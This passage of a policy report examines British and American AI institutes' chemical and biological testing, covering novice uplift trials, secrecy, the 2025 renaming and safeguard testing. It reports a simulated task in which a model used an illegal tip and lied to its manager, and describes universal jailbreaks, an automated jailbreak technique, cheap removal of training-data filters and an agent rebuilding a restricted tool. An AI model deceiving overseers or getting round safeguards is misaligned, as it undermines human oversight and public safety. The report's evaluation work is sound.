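In the first row, three people succeeded with o1 and one without it, but this difference could be due to chance. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. The other two rows are weaker evidence still, because the groups differ by only one person, the smallest difference possible with seven or five successes.

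The gap narrowed on the second attempt, which might mean that o1 helped people succeed sooner but didn't enable anyone who would otherwise have failed, though ten people are too few to tell. Specialists helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than those of novices working alone. Most of the internet group eventually completed the steps, so there was little room for a model to improve on their results.

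Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged these limits and called the work a pilot. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary from five months earlier, was less careful and said the findings showed ways AI can improve a novice's skills in complex experiments. The paper claims only that the results are "consistent with" such an effect, and the data support no stronger claim.

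The observations of how people used the models are more informative than the success rates, and they revealed problems that a written biology test would have missed. In early trials of the version with vision and voice, volunteers found the interface distracting and generally went back to written instructions. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team had fewer such problems with o1, but users complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

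The team concluded that future studies should focus on how a model changes people's behaviour, and that tests of statistical significance make little sense for uplift because people and conditions vary too much. They are right that a study of ten people is best used for description. But officials deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards want to know how large its effect is, and variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues took that view, recommending studies large enough to detect any effect that matters.

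The two positions are closer than they sound, because Romero-Severson and colleagues also wanted larger studies. They suggested a group of at least 100 if the imagined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. Since no one can run such a study for every new model, they proposed that several organisations jointly run one or a few large ones, find out where a model helps, and build automated tests around those points. This is similar to the UK institute's hope of basing its written tasks on questions from human uplift studies.

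Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund, its human-subjects board approved it, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. Neither institute appears in the paper's account of who did the work. Los Alamos was one of the ten laboratories in TRAINS by the time the paper came out, but the study was a project between the laboratory and OpenAI. The study shows what the laboratories can offer and that they can work with companies without going through the institute. By December 2025, o1 was a year old, so the results came too late to inform its release.

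### One test from start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how the American system can work when a test goes through the institute. The steps follow Biden's memorandum and NIST's description of its agreements, but the numbers are invented.

The institute writes 200 unclassified questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory. The developer supplies an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities. An automated marker scores the answers, and the model clearly beats the expert baseline on 30 questions about one type of problem. Everything so far is based on published science, and the institute could release the score.

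Biologists from a national laboratory then read the 30 answers. They might decide that ten repeat a textbook, five contain errors the marker missed, and 15 contain practical judgement that people usually learn only by working in a lab. This review can make a result look better or worse than the score did.

A smaller group with security clearances takes the 15 answers to a secure facility. Biden's memorandum directed the Energy Department to provide expertise and facilities of this kind, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The group compares the answers with what the government knows about attackers. The answers may add little if the attackers of most concern already employ trained biologists, but they are a serious warning if those attackers have repeatedly failed at this type of problem. The group can also ask questions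 too sensitive for the institute's ordinary computers.

The institute must then give the developer feedback it can use, but the company's engineers may not have clearances. The institute may therefore be able to say which kind of question the model should refuse but not why. The developer can strengthen the safeguards and send the model back for another test. Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK institute, described a similar exchange to The Star, saying companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The American agreements are voluntary, so a developer could also release the model unchanged.

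Classification rules can slow testing. A model's answer may come from public sources, but a specialist's confirmation that it would work is new information, which one agency might classify and another might not. The common rules that Homeland Security recommended in 2024 would help, especially when a developer plans to launch a model within a few weeks.

### Secrecy and outside checking

The case for keeping some of this work secret is strong. A detailed report could tell an attacker which model to use and which problems it solves best. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes them useless as a test. Agencies will not share intelligence about attackers with an institute that might reveal how they obtained it, and companies are reluctant to share unreleased models if a public report could expose their trade secrets.

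The AI Security Institute says it does not publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. According to The Star, the institute shares much of its private research with certain government agencies and companies, which are best placed to act on it.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Pencharz and colleagues found that the UK institute's automated marker scored written plans too highly in 2024, and readers could allow for the error because the institute published it. If a similar error occurs in a secret test, only the people with access can find it, and they may be the people who designed the test. The public cannot check the results, whether alarming or reassuring, and neither can most of the legislators who vote on the institutes' budgets.

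Selective publication is another danger, because worrying results could help an institute get more money, and a government may want reassuring ones to promote its AI industry. There is no evidence that either institute has selected its results for such reasons, but outsiders would struggle to tell.

The partners also have their own missions. Los Alamos exists mainly to maintain nuclear weapons, and it funded the study with OpenAI because the subject suited its research programme. The Pentagon wants to use advanced models as well as test them. PNNL's AI centre promotes the use of AI within the laboratory. These missions don't make the partners' scientific judgement wrong, but they do mean that the US institute, with its small budget, chairs a group of much larger organisations that can move their experts to other work when priorities change. The UK institute has reduced this risk by hiring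 its own specialists, though it still needs other organisations' laboratories and intelligence.

The test questions, the dangerous answers and the intelligence about attackers should stay secret. It is much harder to justify withholding the number of experts who took part, their fields, the error rate of the automated marker, or whether anyone outside the testing team reviewed the result. An attacker would gain almost nothing from these facts, and they would let outsiders judge how far to trust a conclusion.

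In 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a risk report by Anthropic and published its assessment, which it called the first of its kind, as listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This kind of review gives the public an outside opinion on material that is too sensitive to publish. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and the organisation under review has to agree to open its files. Either institute could arrange a similar review of its chemical and biological tests, using a reviewer who has a security clearance and did not help design them.

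## The 2025 change from "safety" to "security" in both countries

In the first half of 2025, Britain and the United States each removed "safety" from the name of their AI institute and rewrote its purpose. Britain replaced the word with "security". The new American name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contained neither word, but the institute's new mandate limited its risk testing to national security. Both governments dropped other subjects and kept chemical and biological testing.

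### Britain's announcement and Kyle's letter

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The first example it gave was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

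Crime was the main addition. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and its subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported critics' objections the same day.

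In a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no polling. He also wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He gave no figures, and the institute's published rise in microbiology scores mostly predated that period. He may have been relying on unpublished tests.

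Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. He did not say whether either would test frontier models before release, as the institute could.

The letter also helps show what the government meant by "security". Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, so loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He also gave more detail than the February announcement about the role of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which was helping to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", the government's usual term for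 chemistry and biology.

### Had the work always been about security?

Kyle said in the February announcement that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the day of his letter, he went further and said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, still the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

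This is accurate for chemistry and biology, because the subject had been one of two misuse workstreams for a year, but it is only partly true for the institute as a whole. The UK government had written in the founding paper that "both AI safety and security are in scope", listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, and suggested building tools to check training data for bias.

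The institute had also done some of this work. In an experiment published in February 2024, UK AISI staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend a career for each. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%. Staff also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and found that the stereotypes persisted in newer models.

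Kyle's claim is easier to defend if he meant that bias had never been the institute's main concern. By February 2024 the team had decided that its next studies of society would focus on how models affect people's psychology and beliefs. Kyle also chose his words to Parliament with some care, saying that the work did not "centre on" bias. Neither he nor the institute named a bias project that the change had ended. Still, the government had removed a subject from the remit, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that nothing would change.

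The institute's one-sentence mission statement also changed. On the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page, the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. On the AI Security Institute's *About us* page, it is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the sentence adds that the institute develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Neither version mentions weapons or national security.

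A better guide is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which appeared by early May 2025, when the trade association techUK (2025) summarised it. It sets out six areas of risk, which can be compared with the four in the founding paper:

| Subject | November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | An example of misuse | One of six areas, "dual-use science" |
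| Cyber attacks | An example of misuse | One of six areas |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Part of a new area, "criminal misuse" |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Under both misuse and societal impacts | One of six areas, "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | One of four areas, "societal impacts" | One of six areas, "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Outside the institute's focus |
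| Loss of control | One of four areas | One of six areas, "autonomous systems" |
| Strength of safeguards | One of four areas | Work for a separate team |

Most of the founding subjects therefore survived in some form, and two of the six areas concern society rather than weapons or crime. The institute's criteria for choosing subjects changed slightly. In 2024 it looked for subjects with the greatest potential for harm and those where government had special expertise. The new agenda treats a threat to national security as a reason in itself, alongside severe and widespread harm, and chemistry and biology meet both criteria.

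### The American institute between January and June 2025

The US institute survived Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order because its existence did not depend on the order, but the repeal ended the requirement that companies report their safety tests to the government. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins's commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, illustrates the effect on biology with Evo 2, a biological AI model released in February 2025, a month after the repeal. Training Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations, more than 20 times the order's reporting threshold for biological models.

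The institute then spent more than four months without a clear place in the new administration. It changed significantly early in Trump's term, and observers expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its yearly allocation in November 2026 matched the sum Congress had made available in 2024, according to an AP story carried by ABC News, so the institute seems to have escaped a lasting cut.

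Some work on chemistry began in these months. In February 2025 the institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, announced a partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the partnership's first product, a chemistry benchmark, appeared more than a year and a half later. By then the institute had changed its name twice.

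Outside experts also lobbied for this work. In March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised the White House on its planned AI strategy under the heading "Biosecurity is a Good Investment for National Security and the Market". One of its main requests was that the government require the institute to prioritize biological risks.

### The June 2025 mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and mandate on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute would stay inside NIST and keep working with developers on a voluntary basis. Its unclassified tests for national security risks would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

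Much of this repeated the memorandum Biden had signed in October 2024. Trump had not withdrawn it, so the institute formally had two sets of instructions for a year.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Commerce mandate, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and joint research | Stayed |
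| Cyber, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Unclassified tests | Unclassified tests | Stayed |
| Work with other agencies | Shared tests and results | Joint development of methods and tests | Stayed |
| System autonomy | Unclassified tests | No mention | Went |
| Discrimination and privacy | Tests where appropriate | No mention | Went |
| Deadlines | Tests of at least two models within 180 days | None | Went |
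| Reports to the president | At least once a year | No mention | Went |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific testing task | Tests of their abilities, hidden flaws and foreign influence | Added |
| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" rules | Added |
| Technical standards | Guidance for developers | Guidance, plus American dominance of international standards | Widened |

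The institute no longer had deadlines for its chemistry and biology tasks or had to report on them to the president, but both subjects remained part of its mission. The new tasks had more to do with competition between countries. They gave a small staff several more jobs, and neither Lutnick nor his department said how the institute should divide its time.

### What "demonstrable" may exclude

The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable". The more plausible meaning is that a test can show the dangerous ability today, since requiring the harm to have already happened would probably rule out even chemistry and biology. Chemistry, biology and cyber security easily meet this definition, but so do some subjects that Lutnick left out. The British career experiment showed bias by simply comparing percentages. Deception by a model was demonstrable too. For the Bletchley summit, the British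 partner Apollo Research built a simulated stock-trading task in which a model acted on an illegal tip about 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it.

The limit to national security risks therefore matters at least as much as the word "demonstrable", because it rules out most work on discrimination, whether or not anyone can demonstrate the discrimination. "Demonstrable" probably excludes risks that depend on forecasts of future systems, especially the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The list also omits system autonomy, which Biden had listed directly after chemical weapons, and this supports that reading. The reading is still an inference, because the words "such as" leave the list open.

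The word "demonstrable" may also have mattered less in practice than it seems. The House Science Committee (2026) left it out when summarising the mandate for a January hearing, but listed the same three risks. New evidence could bring autonomy back into scope without any change in the wording. By November 2026, AP was describing mounting reports of AI agents out of control, which would make that risk difficult to call hypothetical.

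A strict reading would also give governments less warning of biological risks, because they would wait until an ability was demonstrable. Early warning was one of the main arguments for testing models before release.

### The AI Action Plan's duties on biological risk

The White House took a more forward-looking view in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which it published in July. The plan warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends two actions for the US institute on this subject:

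- Lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about these weapons and about cyber attacks
- Build national security tests and keep them up to date, together with security agencies and research institutions

The recommendation to build tests appears again, word for word, in a separate section on biosecurity. Of the three actions in that section, the institute was responsible only for testing models. The other two belong to other parts of government and concern the supply of synthetic DNA. One would require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen customers and orders, and the other would help suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

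The plan also gives a reason for testing that had been less prominent. Because American companies lead the field, the risks found in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this argument, testing an American model is useful even if its developer protects it perfectly, because the government learns what to expect from a Chinese model a year or so later.

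Hopkins welcomed these recommendations but repeated her centre's earlier advice to put pandemic risks first. She also wanted the institute to test a very small number of biological AI models. She argued that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also help create one more dangerous than any that exists. The plan includes neither proposal and provides no money or deadlines for the institute's duties on weapons.

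### Changes in practice

Much of what changed in 2025 was language, but some changes in teams and projects are documented. Britain's criminal misuse team is the clearest example. By May 2025 the UK institute had tested a range of models with its own questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and had used another model to grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The team was still forming in July, when the institute was advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

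There is no comparable evidence for chemistry and biology. The February announcement and Kyle's letter gave no budget or staff numbers. The research agenda describes the cyber, crime and autonomy work in some detail but withholds everything about dual-use science. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chem-bio team gained people or money in the year ministers put its subject first.

In the United States, the task of assessing foreign systems led the institute to a new kind of project, a published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The TRAINS Taskforce kept its purpose and gained members. The agreements with developers changed more slowly. Axios reported in May 2026, eleven months after the renaming, that the institute had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

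Control of the US institute also changed more in 2026 than in 2025. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a 12 October report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the institute. The White House attributed the plan to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, but an institute under closer political control may find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

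### Why chemistry and biology survived

The best evidence suggests that chemical and biological testing survived the change partly because it was already part of the work. Britain had a chem-bio workstream, a set of private questions and specialist staff before Kyle arrived. The American mandate lists cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the same order as Biden's memorandum, so whoever wrote it probably started from the earlier list. But prior inclusion was not enough by itself, because system autonomy was also on the earlier American list and bias was in the British remit, and both were dropped.

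The new American administration's politics help to explain the difference. Lutnick objected to censorship and regulation, but testing whether a model can help someone make chemical weapons does not involve judging political speech, and voluntary tests do not regulate anyone. The administration was also interested in dangerous biology. An executive order of May 2025 renewed the policy of screening synthetic DNA, and the White House website has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". The subject therefore suited the administration, but Lutnick gave no reason for keeping it, so his motive is not known.

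Outside support may have helped the institute keep its core mission. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie credited lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public with preserving that mission. An advocacy group has an interest in saying so, but later events fit the claim. In June 2026 the Republican-majority House science committee advanced a bill to write the institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It is less clear that the Johns Hopkins request to prioritize biology had an effect, because Lutnick named biosecurity without ranking it above the other risks.

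Many people suspect that British ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, although Kyle's letter did not mention American views and no published document shows that they influenced him. The circumstances are consistent with that motive. Mark Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the renaming came after Britain and the United States refused to sign a new international agreement on AI. A British testing body could also easily have clashed with the Trump administration over bias and free speech.

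Even if the suspicion is right, it explains the new name and the sentence about bias much better than it explains the weapons work. The UK institute was already testing models for chemical and biological abilities when Biden was president, and Kyle put the subject first in Munich more than three months before Lutnick announced what the American institute would keep.

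## Testing since the renaming: results of 2025 and 2026

The UK institute published almost no results on chemistry and biology in the ten months after its renaming. On 18 December 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary published the same day, says the institute had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

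By then, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and the chapter on chemistry and biology deals with general-purpose language models. UK AISI wanted to show broad trends rather than compare products, so readers can see how quickly the best scores rose but cannot look up a particular model's scores.

### Scores relative to experts

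The basic test was again a set of private, open-ended questions, with more than 280 each in biology and chemistry. They covered experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. A model first beat the human experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year. By late 2025, the best biology score was 60% above the expert baseline.

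That 60% is relative. The experts scored 38% in biology, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61% (38 × 1.6), a lead of about 23 percentage points.

AISI's summary gives two different baselines for biology. Its chart shows 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry, but the text above the chart puts the average for biology PhD holders at 40–50%. The full report has the same two chart figures and gives "approximately 40-50%" as the range for PhD holders on both sets of questions. The range is probably a rounded version of 38% and 48% that the summary's writer applied to biology alone. The right baseline for biology is 38%, because the chart compares the models with that figure. The difference matters a little, since a 60% lead would mean a score of about 61% with a baseline of 38%, but 72% with a baseline of 45%.

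The institute made the questions difficult on purpose, so a score of 61% is impressive. But the model still makes mistakes, and a novice might miss many that a specialist would catch.

The baseline has its own weaknesses. The experts had PhDs or equivalent experience, for which the institute's example is four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know little about why an experiment failed. The chapter also doesn't give the number of experts, which matters because the 2024 baseline relied on two or three people for some groups of questions.

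| Test | Expert score | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% better than experts, or about 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Better than experts, by less than in biology |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% better than experts, or about 83% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Better than experts |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Better than experts on two of the three |

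### Troubleshooting and written plans

The troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to do. A model first outperformed the experts on these questions in mid-2024. By the time of the report, every frontier model the institute tested could do so.

Other tests paired a photograph, such as one of a petri dish or an instrument's display, with a question worded as a novice might ask it. Models did much worse than the experts on these tests until the second quarter of 2025. A novice who cannot describe a problem in technical language can still photograph it, so a model's ability to interpret photographs may matter more to beginners than a high score on written questions.

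The institute also repeated its test of long written plans, or protocols, with three tasks from bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Models first reached the "feasible" score of 5 out of 10 in late 2024.

The automated marker had been too generous in 2024. This time the institute had some of the protocols carried out in a wet lab and reported that they were feasible. That is much better evidence than another review of the written protocols. But in the chapter the institute does not report how many protocols it tested, how it chose them or whether any failed, so it gives no error rate for the marker.

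Models did less well when a computer-based design task had several stages. They could reliably retrieve genetic sequences from a public database when given the references, and were getting better at finding them without references. They still struggled to assemble a complete design in the right order. UK AISI suggested that AI might cut such work from weeks to days, but the chapter includes no timed comparison to support that estimate.

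### What "almost five times" means

The most widely reported finding came from a human uplift study in which people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for virus recovery (producing a virus in a laboratory from its genetic material). Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

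Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". Odds and likelihood are different quantities. If $p$ is the share of people who succeed, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

"Almost five times" is a fair description of the odds ratio of 4.7 only when success is rare without AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34% with AI, making success 3.4 times as likely. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a rate of 82% with AI, making success about 1.6 times as likely. The chapter gives neither group's success rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many times as likely success was with AI.

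The chapter also omits the sample size. The reported interval implies at least about 130 people per group, assuming that it is a 95% interval, that each person wrote one protocol and that the institute directly compared two equal groups. That would make the study one of the larger ones of its kind. The effect is too large to attribute to chance, since even the bottom of the interval is nearly a threefold rise in the odds.

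Transformer added that the institute had tested this capability in a real wet lab, but the laboratory work was done to check selected protocols written by AI. The 4.7 result is about whether plans written by novices were feasible.

On practical work, the institute reported only that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate for novices without a model, so these results do not measure uplift. The link between heavier use and success is also ambiguous, because the most determined novices may have both asked the model more questions and worked harder in the lab.

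### The largest laboratory trial

Two months later a much more detailed study of practical work appeared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a randomised trial with 153 novices. Its organiser, the research group Active Site, called it the largest and longest in-person trial on AI and biology in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

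The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants came for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half of them studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off.

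Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues chose in advance to use completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

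The interval is so wide because very few people finished. The team had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The individual tasks were more encouraging for the AI group:

- In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. This fell just short of statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
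- Across the four main tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.
- Success rates were higher with AI for four of the five tasks.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, although it uses far more of the data.

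The trial is best treated as independent evidence on the institutes' question, because neither institute appears among its authors or funders. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety, and two philanthropic organizations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The only visible British link is Alex Anwyl-Irvine, who sat on the trial's advisory board and is also listed among the contributors to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On the American side, the statistician who assigned people to groups used NIST's public source of random numbers.

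### How both results can be true

Volunteers in the British study wrote a plan, which a language model can do almost entirely by itself, while those in the trial had to carry one out. The model could not do the pipetting or judge by eye whether the cells looked healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows how a technique should look.

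A second study with novices fits this explanation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Yet the models often scored higher alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices sometimes prevented correct answers.

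| Study | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Write a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang | Solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely | 0.74–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete all three core tasks | 0.79 times as likely | 0.24–2.62 |

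Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. In the cell culture result, 69% against 55%, the ratio of probabilities is 1.25 and the ratio of odds is about 1.8. The institute reported the odds ratio, as medical researchers often do, while the trial paper reported the ratio of probabilities.

Help with one step also does little to get people through the whole task if nearly everyone fails at the next. In the trial, that next step was often molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), for which the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right materials.

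The trial seriously challenges conclusions drawn from written tests. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, one of the trial's researchers recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI group could use o3 from the first day, but access to it and competing models did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks.

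This result may understate the risk. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they did not use the ability in which models had just overtaken the experts. People may also become better at using AI, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

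The trial also casts some doubt on UK AISI's claim that heavier users did better, because the amount of AI use did not reliably predict success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues grouped the institute's laboratory work with the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues and a study by Anthropic, and called such studies rare and either very small or short. Only the institute can show whether that description is fair to its own experiments, and it said in December 2025 that it hoped to publish more of the results.

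Even a precise estimate of uplift would not translate directly into risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double. These forecasts are opinions, but they illustrate how much an attack depends on factors other than uplift. The same forecasters overestimated both groups in the completed trial, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks before the results were known.

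### Safeguards against biological misuse

By 2025 the best safeguards took much more effort to defeat. The UK institute's red team looks for "universal jailbreaks", its term for attacks that make a protected model answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. It compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, to defeat the second's. Once the attack worked, the first model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the second with 89%.

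This is progress since May 2024, when simple attacks worked on all four models that UK AISI tested. But the institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it examined. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The fortyfold figure covers only two models and measures only skilled attackers' time. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It also found large differences between models released at about the same time, some of which could be bypassed with jailbreaks that anyone could find. Someone looking for help can choose the least protected of several capable models, so the best-protected model is a poor guide to what the public can obtain.

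Biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute usually found it much easier to get harmful answers about others. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them, and more capable models were not automatically better protected. This suggests that government testing can strengthen safeguards if it persuades developers to do more.

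In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to the list of posts on AISI's website. This makes the earlier figure of seven hours look less reassuring, because if software can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert labour may no longer be a good measure of how hard a model is to break.

The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so abilities that only protected models have today will later appear in unprotected ones. The report puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The institute believes that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and others time to prepare. A safeguard that specialists can break after a day's work may still serve that purpose.

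### Protecting models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, users can remove monitoring and refusals, so these safeguards offer little protection. An alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study with co-authors from the UK institute, found that this made language models much worse at questions related to biological threats without harming their general abilities. The effect also withstood considerable tampering.

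The next test of this safeguard was less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) applied it to biological AI models, which developers typically release openly. The 12 authors, seven of whom work at the institute, trained protein models of five sizes with and without data on viral proteins and compared the results.

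The filter weakened predictions mainly for viral proteins. As unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting the effects of changes in proteins. Filtered models gained 99% of that improvement for ordinary proteins but only 36% for viral ones, and the difference between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the filter gave much less protection against others.

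Further training could also undo the protection, restoring even the largest model's missing performance for about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data. They calculated that reversing the same safeguard in an ordinary language model would cost less than $100. Doing so would take some skill in machine learning, which still rules out many people, though AI models are making that skill easier to obtain.

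The British result shows whether the effect lasts once someone else has the model. The ESM3 comparison, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had cited to the US institute in 2024, left that question open.

A developer can also keep a biological model private and let only approved users run it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could get around this restriction by rebuilding the tool from its published description. The UK institute carried out the work with SecureBio.

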